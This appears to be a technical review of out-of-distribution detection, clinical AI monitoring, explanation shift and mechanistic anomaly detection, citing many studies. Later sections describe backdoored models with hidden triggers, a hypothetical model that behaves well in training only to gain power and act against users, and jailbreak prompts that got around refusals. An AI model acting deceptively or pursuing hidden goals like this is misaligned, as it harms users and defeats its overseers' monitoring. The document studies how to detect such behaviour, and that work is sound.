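In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs nearly as well as the best available rule. They proved that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and it can be impossible even if they don't. But they found conditions under which it is possible, including in image tasks where the unfamiliar images have clearly different content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

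Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic about detecting inputs far from the familiar ones. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one. Their general procedure accepts an input only if the training examples rule out that it is unfamiliar. In this case, the procedure becomes a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rare as the training examples fill the familiar region.

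If the familiar region has a known maximum size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any required accuracy. Otherwise, the number needed depends on the distribution, and nobody can state it in advance. With many features, the number can be very large even for a region of modest size.

Without the gap τ, a detector may fail even with unlimited training data. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that it is not enough for familiar and unfamiliar inputs to be separate, because they can still be arbitrarily close together. The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. If the network has dropped x₂, a detector that measures distance between the network's features cannot use the gap between (2, 2) and (2, −2) in the original data.

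### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that adjusting the scores of classifier-based detectors cannot fix them, because these detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. An output score indicates whether the model is unsure which class to choose, and a distance indicates whether the activations are unusual.

For example, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need features that separate cats from dogs, so its activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

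Output scores also do a poor job of separating ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label, so a model often gives several labels similar scores. When Li and colleagues tested whether output scores could distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 recent image models trained on ImageNet, common output scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 33% for energy in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests.

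In a language task, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar text, but a detector based on output scores missed more than 95% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset and 92% from another, which is about as bad as guessing. The first of those datasets poses the same task, though, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly. If so, missing them would not hurt accuracy, but nobody would learn that the conditions had changed.

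Mukhoti and colleagues address part of the criticism by measuring ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. They measure ambiguity by the spread of the output probabilities and unfamiliarity by the density of training activations. An ambiguous digit can then have uncertain output without being flagged as unfamiliar. This does not help with the dogs, whose activations look like those of cats.

A score meant to detect unfamiliar inputs can also be useful even if it doesn't detect them, because users often care more about whether an answer is wrong than about where the input came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the largest softmax probability separated a CIFAR-10 network's correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 0.93. This doesn't make the score useful for checking explanations, because a model can be confident and correct while its explanation names the wrong feature.

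Li and colleagues also overstate how firmly their experiments establish a limit on detection. They trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples to estimate the best result any detector could achieve with a network's activations, and they call its remaining error irreducible. But their classifier was linear, so a more flexible one might separate inputs that it could not.

Detection improves with larger models, but slowly. Even with the largest model the researchers tested, trained on images from the internet, the linear classifier had an error of more than 5% on near inputs. The best practical detectors did worse than that classifier at every model size. Much of the difference between them disappeared when the researchers restricted Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions among the activations. However, they needed unfamiliar examples to find those directions, and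 the directions that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image often worked worse for another.

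## Do such detectors work on clinical data?

On medical data, detectors range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, depending mostly on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data.

### The wrong body part or the wrong view

Inputs that should never have reached the model are the easiest to detect. Almughamisi and colleagues tested their chest X-ray system on 400 X-rays of limbs and 400 of chests. The system flags an image if any of four scores crosses its threshold: the largest probability, the average uncertainty of the outputs, the energy or the Mahalanobis distance. It flagged all 400 limb X-rays, including one of a foot that the classifier had labelled "no finding". It also wrongly flagged 14 chest X-rays (3.5%). This false alarm rate may be too low, because the chest images came from the data that the researchers had used to select the final network and set the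 thresholds.

Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, trained a generative model on frontal chest X-rays. To test a new image, they searched for the closest image the model could produce, then used a statistical test to decide whether the two matched. This distinguished side views from frontal ones with 97.5% accuracy under the best settings, but as low as 82.5% under others. An edge-detection filter, which uses no neural network, reached 83%.

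These tests are easy because a limb or a side view changes the outline of the whole picture. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adds that hospitals take medical images under standard conditions with dedicated devices. Images of one kind therefore vary little, and other kinds stand out. In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), a detector separated 50 brain MRI images from 50 photographs, X-rays and other images with 99% accuracy. According to the paper, the test did not include harder cases, such as CT scans of the brain and damaged MRI images.

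### Inputs closer to the training data

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 detectors on classifiers for microscope images of tumour cells, video of gallbladder surgery and brain MRI. The near inputs included other tumour types, other operations and brains damaged by strokes. These are averages over the near inputs for four of the detectors:

| Detector | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed |
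|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.532 | 92% |
| Energy | 0.488 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.786 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.961 | 12% |

The first two did about as well as guessing because the classifiers were often confident about unfamiliar images. When the surgery classifier predicted "grasper" (a gripping instrument), its average probability was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs. Detectors based on the output had an average AUROC of 0.337 on the robotic frames, so they usually rated an unfamiliar frame as more familiar than a familiar one.

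The best detector's result should be treated with caution. It uses early layers, which respond to basic properties such as colour and edges, and Gutbrod and colleagues found that it relied heavily on differences in scanners and staining. It did much worse on images of a different tumour type taken with the same scanner and at the same institution as the training data. The researchers had also fitted it using examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital may not have.

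Even this detector had difficulty recognising frames with moderate surgical smoke. The researchers suggest that a network trained to identify instruments encodes little about smoke elsewhere in the picture. This fits the earlier argument that a detector cannot respond to a feature the network has dropped. However, smoke that the network ignores may leave its answers unchanged, and then missing the smoke does no harm.

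In pathology too, detectors worked better on data further from the training data. In one test from *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026), the best method had an AUROC of 0.9996 for slides with a different kind of stain and between 0.94 and 0.99 for slides of other cancers.

### Catching a liver model's mistakes

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could find a model's mistakes, not just unfamiliar scans. The model outlined the liver on CT scans and was already in use at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The scans came from routine care, with 400 from the hospital's own database and 100 from an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries.

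Two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher rated each of the model's outlines from 1 to 5, because nobody had drawn correct outlines for these scans. A rating of 3 or less meant that at least 10% of the liver's slices needed editing. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of the three raters gave it 3 or less.

By this standard, 13 internal outlines and 5 external ones failed. The average ratings were almost identical (4.47 and 4.49), although the internal scans came from 10 scanner models and the external ones from 31. Most failures involved unusual anatomy, such as an enlarged left lobe, large cysts or many tumours. A detector that flagged all scans from unfamiliar scanners would therefore have raised many alarms without finding these failures.

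The researchers compared six detectors. Three use the model's output probabilities: maximum softmax probability, a temperature-scaled version of it that softens the probabilities, and energy. The other three compare five copies of the network, each trained on a different part of the data. One measures how much the copies' predictions vary, and another measures how much their outlines overlap. The third, which the researchers introduced, measures the share of the outlines' surfaces that lies within 2 mm of each other, averaged over all pairs of copies. The numbers of false alarms below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded rates.

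| Detector | Internal failures caught (of 13) | Internal false alarms (of 387) | External failures caught (of 5) | External false alarms (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 | 77 | 2 | 46 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 0 | 38 |
| Temperature scaling | 2 | 14 | 1 | 16 |
| Variation between copies | 10 | 143 | 5 | 44 |
| Overlap of outlines | 11 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| Agreement of surfaces | 13 | 46 | 5 | 22 |

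Comparing the copies worked much better than using the output probabilities. It also took little extra computation, because the hospital already ran all five copies to produce each outline. But the comparison can only reveal a mistake if the copies' outputs differ. If all five don't use the same feature, they may produce the same wrong outline.

The perfect score for surface agreement is based on 18 failures, and a detector that catches only 82% of failures would still have about a 3% chance of catching all 18. It may also miss milder failures. The researchers chose the thresholds on 400 other patients, using one radiologist's labels. On those patients, the share of failures caught minus the false alarm rate was at most 0.64, compared with 0.88 and 0.77 in the two tests. A threshold normally does best on the data used to choose it. The pattern was probably reversed here because this radiologist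 was stricter than the other readers, rating 10% of internal and 12% of external outlines as failures, compared with 3% and 5% by majority vote.

Choosing a threshold this way takes many labelled failures, which are rare if the model is good. Bennett and colleagues warn that a hospital may have to collect new ones each time the model changes.

### Lung slides without cancer

A classifier that distinguishes two types of lung cancer will assign a slide to one of them even if it contains no cancer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, built a system called TRUECAM to prevent this and other errors. For unfamiliar inputs, they used 218 slides of normal tissue from beside lung tumours. These slides look much more like the training slides than an image of a limb looks like an image of a chest.

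TRUECAM divides each slide into tiles and discards those that don't help tell the two cancers apart. Its score for the slide is 1 minus the average of the largest class probability over the remaining tiles. This score separated normal slides from cancer slides with an AUROC of 0.960. A score based on distance from the training data reached 0.910 with the same network. With two larger networks, pretrained on many kinds of pathology slide, the distance-based score did better than the probability-based one (0.983 and 0.993).

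The system also tries to limit its error rate, using a method called conformal prediction:

1. Take patients whose cancer type is known, and record 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct type.
2. Find the value that about 95% of these numbers fall below.
3. For a new patient, list every cancer type whose number falls below that value.
4. If both types are on the list, leave the diagnosis to a pathologist.

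If new patients resemble the earlier ones, the list contains the correct type at least 95% of the time. In tests on 89 patients with lung cancer, TRUECAM left about 15 of them to a pathologist, and the number of wrong diagnoses fell from 14 to fewer than 4. This improvement came from withholding uncertain answers, not from flagging unfamiliar slides.

The guarantee fails when the data include unfamiliar slides. With equal numbers of cancer and normal slides, the list contained the correct type only 47.7% of the time, about half of 95%, because neither cancer type is correct for a normal slide. Flagging and removing 98% of the normal slides raised the figure to 93.1% among the remaining slides, but also removed 13.1% of the cancer slides.

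Most of that gain came from removing slides that had no right answer. A second experiment is better evidence that the flags identify likely mistakes. The researchers applied the classifier to cancer slides from another collection, all of which had a right answer, and it was more accurate on the slides TRUECAM had not flagged.

### How many alarms are right?

Many of these tests used as many unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones, but a hospital may receive very few, and most alarms can then be false. If a share π of scans is unfamiliar, s is the share of those that the detector catches and f is its false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

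sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

If 10 of 1,000 scans are unfamiliar and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of its alarms are right (9 correct and about 50 false). When unfamiliar scans are rare, the false alarm rate affects this share much more than the detection rate does. Catching all 10 unfamiliar scans would raise the share only to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%. At TRUECAM's detection rate of 98% and false alarm rate of 13.1%, only 7% of alarms would be right if 1% of slides were normal tissue.

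The liver evaluation shows the same problem with real frequencies. The best detector raised about 59 alarms on internal scans, of which 13 were right (22%), and about 27 on external scans, of which 5 were right (19%). Such a detector can still save work, because staff would find all 13 internal failures by checking 59 scans instead of 400.

### Detectable, relevant and harmful changes

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separate three properties of a shift. A shift is detectable if a statistical test can distinguish the new data from the old, task-relevant if it changes something that affects the model's output, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

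Researchers have studied monitors that compare whole batches of images instead of judging one image at a time. Each monitor measures how much 200 new chest X-rays differ from 200 reference ones, either in the network's activations or in its outputs. It then shuffles the 400 images into two random groups 999 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the original one, the monitor raises an alarm.

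To create a shift that is detectable but harmless, the researchers used the network's last layer, which computes the logits as z = Wh + b from the activations h. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b,

so the activations change but the output does not. For example, if a score is h₁ + h₂, adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ leaves it the same. The networks had 1,024 activations and 18 outputs, which left 1,013 independent directions for such changes. The researchers made six of them. The activation monitor raised an alarm every time and the output monitor never did.

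They also did the reverse by adding the same amount to each logit for every image. This made the probabilities slightly less accurate but could not change the order of the scores, so AUROC stayed the same. Whether the shift is harmful depends on which measure matters to the hospital.

The main test changed the images in ten ways, such as blur, noise, rotation and brightness, each at three strengths. Across two networks, the activation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unchanged images, both raised alarms in 3% to 7% of cases.

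To test which monitors tracked harm, the researchers used data from one network and nine kinds of change to relate each monitor's reading to the drop in performance. They then used that relationship to predict the drop for the tenth kind in the other network. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average drop, so values below 1 mean that the monitor improved the prediction. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and F1 depends on yes-or-no predictions at a fixed threshold.

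| What the monitor measures | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Change in the distribution of probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Change in average activations | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Change in the distribution of activations | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The best monitor for the Brier score was counterproductive for AUROC and F1, and the best one for AUROC and F1 did not help with the Brier score. Badea and colleagues conclude that no monitor is best for every purpose. Monitoring the distribution of probabilities was a reasonable compromise because it helped with all three metrics.

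The distinction between detectable and harmful shifts follows from the algebra of the last layer, but the ranking of monitors is less certain. The researchers planned only the Brier comparison in advance, neither network reached their minimum AUROC of 0.75, and the image changes were artificial. When they repeated the work with two networks that passed 0.75, the harmless changes again triggered only the activation monitor, but this time the activation monitors also helped predict the Brier score.

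Monitoring only a model's outputs can miss changes in the data that make an explanation less faithful. The invented waterbird model identifies waterbirds by the background but is explained as going by the bird. It answers "waterbird" for half of the photographs both before and after mismatched backgrounds become common. An output monitor would therefore find no change, although the model's accuracy and the explanation's fidelity both fall. An activation monitor could detect the change if the network also encodes the bird.

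### Monitoring in hospitals

Evidence from live use is scarce. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) states that radiology departments commonly do not monitor AI tools after introducing them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms it has in use, and notes that few such reports exist. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. The liver evaluation used past scans, and nobody has yet tested TRUECAM with pathologists in their daily work.

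In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed a monitoring system at two British NHS trusts. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on past images to simulate live use. The system monitored the images, the products' outputs and how often human readers accepted those outputs.

Most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix, and the outputs were mostly stable. The number of unusual images means little by itself, because the threshold would flag up to about a tenth of any collection. At one trust, readers accepted the AI's findings more often as the sessions went on. The researchers suggest this was growing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but readers might also have learned that the products were usually right. The researchers could report on images and outputs from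 only one trust, because the system kept raw data for only 30 days and they collected the second trust's data too late.

Monitors that need no labels are attractive because labels arrive late. According to *Validation is not enough* (2026), confirming a sepsis diagnosis typically takes days to weeks. In the meantime, a hospital can track missing data, delays and how often the model raises an alert.

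The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime, but it does not require them to use an OOD detector. Waiting for incident reports is unlikely to be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices, according to a British commentary, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026). Problems are hardest to detect when AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, because there is no human report to compare with the AI's.

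The commentary suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal. Unlike a detector, this can find mistakes on images that resemble the training data. But the sample has to be fairly large. If the AI is wrong about 1 in 200 of these X-rays, a sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of including at least one mistake.

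## Can a change in a model's reasoning show that an explanation no longer applies?

An explanation of a model describes the calculation that produces its answers, so monitoring that calculation might show when the explanation stops applying. "Reasoning" here means this calculation, whether or not the model writes anything down. The calculation can change on an input that looks ordinary and stay the same on one that looks strange. Paul Christiano made this point in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety.

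### Comparing attributions instead of inputs

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, watch the calculation through SHAP credits. Their method is for models that work on tables of data:

1. Train the model, keeping some familiar records out of its training.
2. Compute the SHAP credits for those records and for a batch of new ones.
3. Label each list of credits "old" or "new", and train a second classifier to predict the label from the credits.
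4. Measure the second classifier's AUROC on lists it did not train on. A value near 0.5 means that it cannot tell old credits from new ones, and a higher value means that the credits have shifted.

If the second classifier is a logistic regression, its weights indicate which features' credits changed.

For example, suppose a model returns x₁x₂, where each feature is 1 or −1 equally often. The features are independent in training but always equal later. Each feature's own distribution stays the same, so comparing inputs one feature at a time shows no difference. With independent replacement, SHAP credits each feature with x₁x₂/2. This credit is 0.5 or −0.5 equally often in training but always 0.5 later, so the second classifier can reach an AUROC of 0.75.

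The opposite happens if an unused feature x₃ changes. Comparing inputs raises an alarm, but x₃ still gets no credit and the other features' credits stay the same. The table adds two more cases. In the third row, x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2 in training, and they later swap ranges.

| Model | What changes | Shift in single inputs? | Shift in outputs? | Shift in credits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
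| x₁x₂ | x₁ and x₂ become equal | no | yes | yes |
| x₁x₂ | Unused x₃ increases | yes | no | no |
| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ and x₂ swap ranges | yes | no | yes |
| Any | Only the right answers | no | no | no |

None of these comparisons can detect concept shift (the last row) without new labels. Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot predict how much accuracy will fall.

SHAP calculates credits from the inputs with a fixed model and fixed reference data, so credits contain no information that the inputs lack. With enough data, the best possible classifier of whole inputs would separate old inputs from new ones at least as well as any classifier of credits. But credits leave out changes the model ignores, and they can make some of the remaining changes easy for a simple classifier to find.

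### How well explanation shift worked

Mougan and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of gradual shift. In one, two features of an artificial dataset became increasingly correlated. In the other, a model trained to predict income from the census records of white Americans received data with a growing share of people from another group. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the size of the shift, for models made of many decision trees.

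| What the measure compares | Features become correlated | New group appears |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP credits | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Distribution of outputs | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Whole inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |

Only the credits and the outputs were near the top in both tests, with the credits slightly ahead. The whole-input classifier probably failed the first test because it was too simple to detect a change in how two features vary together.

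The researchers also trained an income model on Californian records from 2014 and applied it to records from 2018. The credits shifted least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most to the difference. The method's clearest advantage over monitoring outputs is that it gives staff a feature to investigate.

It doesn't measure how much of a change in outputs that feature explains. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar measurement for a change in a model's average prediction. It divides the change among subgroup shares, such as the share of applicants who have jobs, and reports the remainder. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted breast cancer, the remainder ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the change, depending on which tree supplied the subgroups. The method uses the tree with the smallest remainder. A small remainder is encouraging,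 but it can also occur when unexplained increases in some subgroups cancel unexplained decreases in others.

### What the alarm inherits from SHAP

The alarm also depends on how SHAP fills in missing features. If it conditions on the features that are present, a change in the data's correlations can change the credits and set off a false alarm even though the model has stayed the same.

In one of the worked examples in *Explanation Shift*, two independent features of a linear model become correlated, and the formula for their credits changes only because the calculation conditions on the new data. Conditioning can also let a feature that the model doesn't use set off the alarm. Independent replacement avoids both problems, but a shift in credits may then partly reflect how the model treats records that could not exist.

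The AUROC depends on the models as well as the data. For one census shift, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 across combinations of income model and second classifier. A hospital or bank therefore could not adopt a threshold from someone else's system.

Decision trees with one or two levels, which can use at most three features, showed almost no shift in credits, while deeper trees showed more. If using few features made explanations stop applying, the shallower trees might seem more likely to show the larger shift, but a shift in credits is not the same as a loss of fidelity.

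### Asking whether the usual reason still applies

ARC's proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, is more ambitious. Its main example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts images of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber swaps it for a good fake, the model may predict the same images for a different reason. The proposal has three steps:

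1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Explain, from the model's weights, why it predicts a diamond in those cases.
3. Test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case, and flag the case if it does not.

More generally, let f be the model's output and E[f] its average on trusted data. For a new input x*, we ask how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that make f vary on trusted data. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ is always 0 in the trusted data, so the explanation is that the output follows x₁. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 5 and the explanation accounts for only 2. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the input is very unusual, but the explanation accounts for the whole output.

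In this small case, the unexplained part is the difference between the model and its explanation, so the check measures the explanation's fidelity on each input. Measuring fidelity to the output is not enough in the vault example, because "The cameras will show a diamond" correctly predicts the model's output with or without a robbery. Fidelity stays high even though the reason for the output has changed.

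Nobody had a method for applying the proposal to a large model. ARC acknowledged that it lacked an adequate definition of "explanation" and that finding explanations might be impossible. Counterfactual simulation, which predicted a language model's errors well, avoids part of this difficulty because a person proposes the mechanism.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former member of Christiano's group, describes several obstacles. The most basic is that "the usual reason" has no clear boundary. Suppose a robber attacks with tiny robots, which never appeared in the trusted cases, and the AI guarding the vault defeats them with robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but it is hard to see why an algorithm should count this defense as the usual reason and a tampered camera as a new one. The writer expects false alarms even when a robber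 brings an unfamiliar drill, though others at ARC expected them only in stranger cases.

A broad definition of the usual reason has the opposite problem. A model that behaved well in training only to gain power later might act against its users for the same reason, and the alarm would miss this because the reason had not changed.

ARC sometimes studied an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right behaviour and the alarm has to detect when a fast model would depart from it. This makes clear what counts as an anomaly, but the two models may have no matching parts. In chess, the slow model could search every possible continuation, while the fast one picks moves using patterns learned in training. They often choose the same move, but no part of the fast model has to correspond to a step of the search.

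ARC also hoped to tell tampering from harmless novelty by deleting some of an AI's planned actions. Half-finished tampering would leave the cameras showing conflicting images, whereas half-finished protection might lose the diamond but would leave the images consistent. According to the essay, this test fails if a robber is also attacking the cameras, because deleting half of an honest AI's actions would leave some cameras undefended, and the images would conflict in that case too.

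These are one researcher's judgements. According to the essay, the disagreement over false alarms is hard to settle because no working algorithm exists. But the objection about boundaries does not depend on the algorithm, because any alarm for new reasoning needs a rule for deciding which differences matter.

### Models that answer in two ways

Researchers have tested simpler alarms on models they trained to use two methods. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For addition, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 is 36.

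They ran probes at every layer and measured the Mahalanobis distance between the probes' outputs on each new question and their outputs on Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the probes.

This early result was probably too favourable. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so an alarm could succeed by detecting a different name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character, with different names in the trusted and test questions. In a comparison using one detector, performance improved only on modular addition and became much worse on many other tasks.

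They then tried many detectors on two language models. These are average AUROCs for some of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Is a city's population above 30,000? | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked on every task and model. The population result for Llama is hard to interpret because the share of "yes" answers differed greatly between easy and hard questions. The detectors failed more clearly on the reviews, where even the best one reached only 0.76 although the models had learned to treat the two characters differently.

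Johnston and colleagues also compared detectors that used activations with detectors that used attributions, here estimates of how altering each attention head's output affects the answer. The activation detectors, including those based on SAE latents, mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases. Attribution detectors were somewhat more independent and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation detectors did not. But they were worse overall, and simply combining the two signals did not help.

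### Changing the weights slightly

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether two inputs depend on the same parts of a model. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on both inputs. The loss measures how strongly the model still supports its original answer. If two inputs use the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together.

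Suppose four changes give a trusted input losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the same changes give a new input losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1. If they give it losses of 3, 1, 1 and 3, the correlation is 0. The new input's basic score is its average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low score flags the input.

The researchers argue that if trusted inputs do not need a mechanism, it will depend mostly on weights that can change without affecting those inputs. They checked this in a small digit-recognition network that they had also trained to give a fixed answer when an image contained a noise pattern. It took 208 directions among the weights to account for 90% of the loss's sensitivity on ordinary images, and 1,605 on images with the pattern. An omitted branch that rarely affects familiar inputs might have the same property, although the experiment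 did not test one.

One language model had a hidden response, a fixed hostile reply that it gave when the user's biography described a software engineer. The new score detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation detectors. For a simpler trigger, the new score's AUROC was at least 0.987 in two models.

These results don't show that the method detects changed reasoning in general. The hostile reply is very different from an ordinary one, and the score is calculated from the loss on the reply, so the score may partly reflect unusual text. A test on the original Alice and Bob addition models avoids this problem because every answer is "True" or "False". In that test, a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another reached a perfect 1.0. But the characters' names still differed, and the test questions were no harder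 than the trusted ones.

The advantage also disappeared for inputs that were only unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the version that scores images one at a time had an AUROC of 0.865 on near images, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector. A network may process many unfamiliar images in the usual way. A high score for those images would be correct, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

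The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a two-billion-weight model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast detector first and using the method only on the inputs it flags. The method also needs trusted examples on which the model's internal mechanisms are normal, not just its answers.

### Extra SAE features as a warning

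Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use sparse autoencoders as an alarm without interpreting any of the latents. They expect an unfamiliar input to activate more latents than usual, or unusual ones, or to be harder to reconstruct. Their energy score combines these signs:

F = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here h is the activation vector, ĥ is its reconstruction, s is the median reconstruction error on training text, zᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. At a strength of 1, a latent active in half of the training examples adds 0, and one active in 1% of them adds 4.6.

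The researchers trained a small language model on children's stories without typing errors, then tested it on stories with errors added. Adding an error to every word activated nearly 30% more latents. When a fifth of the words had errors, the energy score separated altered stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance. When four-fifths of the words had errors, both AUROCs were above 0.98.

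They also added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had errors. As the share of errors grew, accuracy fell further and more latents became active.

This shows that the two change together as text gets worse, but not that the model is more often wrong on questions that activate more latents when the number of typing errors is the same. Typing errors can also make Llama split words into more tokens, which alone could activate extra latents. The small story model avoided this problem because it read one character at a time, but the researchers did not test it on the exam.

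In the study's one result for individual prompts, the number of extra active latents distinguished prompts that got around Llama's refusals from those that failed to with 67.8% accuracy. That is better than guessing, but too weak to rely on alone.

### Do these alarms track fidelity?

None of these studies shows that its alarm corresponds to a loss of fidelity. The invented waterbird models illustrate how one can occur without the other. The table assumes SHAP values computed with independent replacement, using the training photographs as reference data.

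| Model goes by | Explanation | What changes later | Fidelity | Do credits shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | Water backgrounds become more common | 100% → 100% | yes |
| Background | Bird | Mismatches become common | 98% → 50% | no |
| Background, except in close-ups, where it goes by the bird | Background | Mismatches and close-ups become common | 99.98% → 80% | yes |

The first row is a false alarm. In the second row, the credits and the model's outputs stay the same because water is as common as before. The alarm works in the third row because the bird gets almost no credit in ordinary photographs but a credit of about 0.25 or −0.25 in close-ups. The alarm can therefore detect when the model starts using an omitted branch, but it can miss a correlated stand-in. Someone who compared the original credits with the explanation in the second row would notice that the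 bird had never received any credit.

The Alice and Bob experiments provide some evidence. Suppose the explanation of a model on trusted questions is "it answers correctly". This explanation still predicts what the model should output on questions where Bob's faulty rule gives the correct answer, so an alarm for lost fidelity should do no better than chance on them. But Johnston and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance detected Bob slightly better on those questions than on questions where the rules disagreed. For Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 where the rules agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed, and for Llama it was 0.750 and 0.712. Mahalanobis distance was responding to a different context or method, whether or not the explanation gave the wrong answer.

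The energy score comes closest to measuring fidelity because it includes the SAE's reconstruction error, but Suresh and colleagues did not test whether replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction changed the output more when the score was higher. A small error could still matter, as it did in the simplified bracket models.

To test this directly, researchers could run a model and its explanation on shifted inputs, record where the two disagree, and measure how well a change in the model's reasoning identifies those inputs. For heatmaps and written descriptions, where detecting such failures would be most useful, they would first have to turn the explanation into definite predictions on a sample of inputs.
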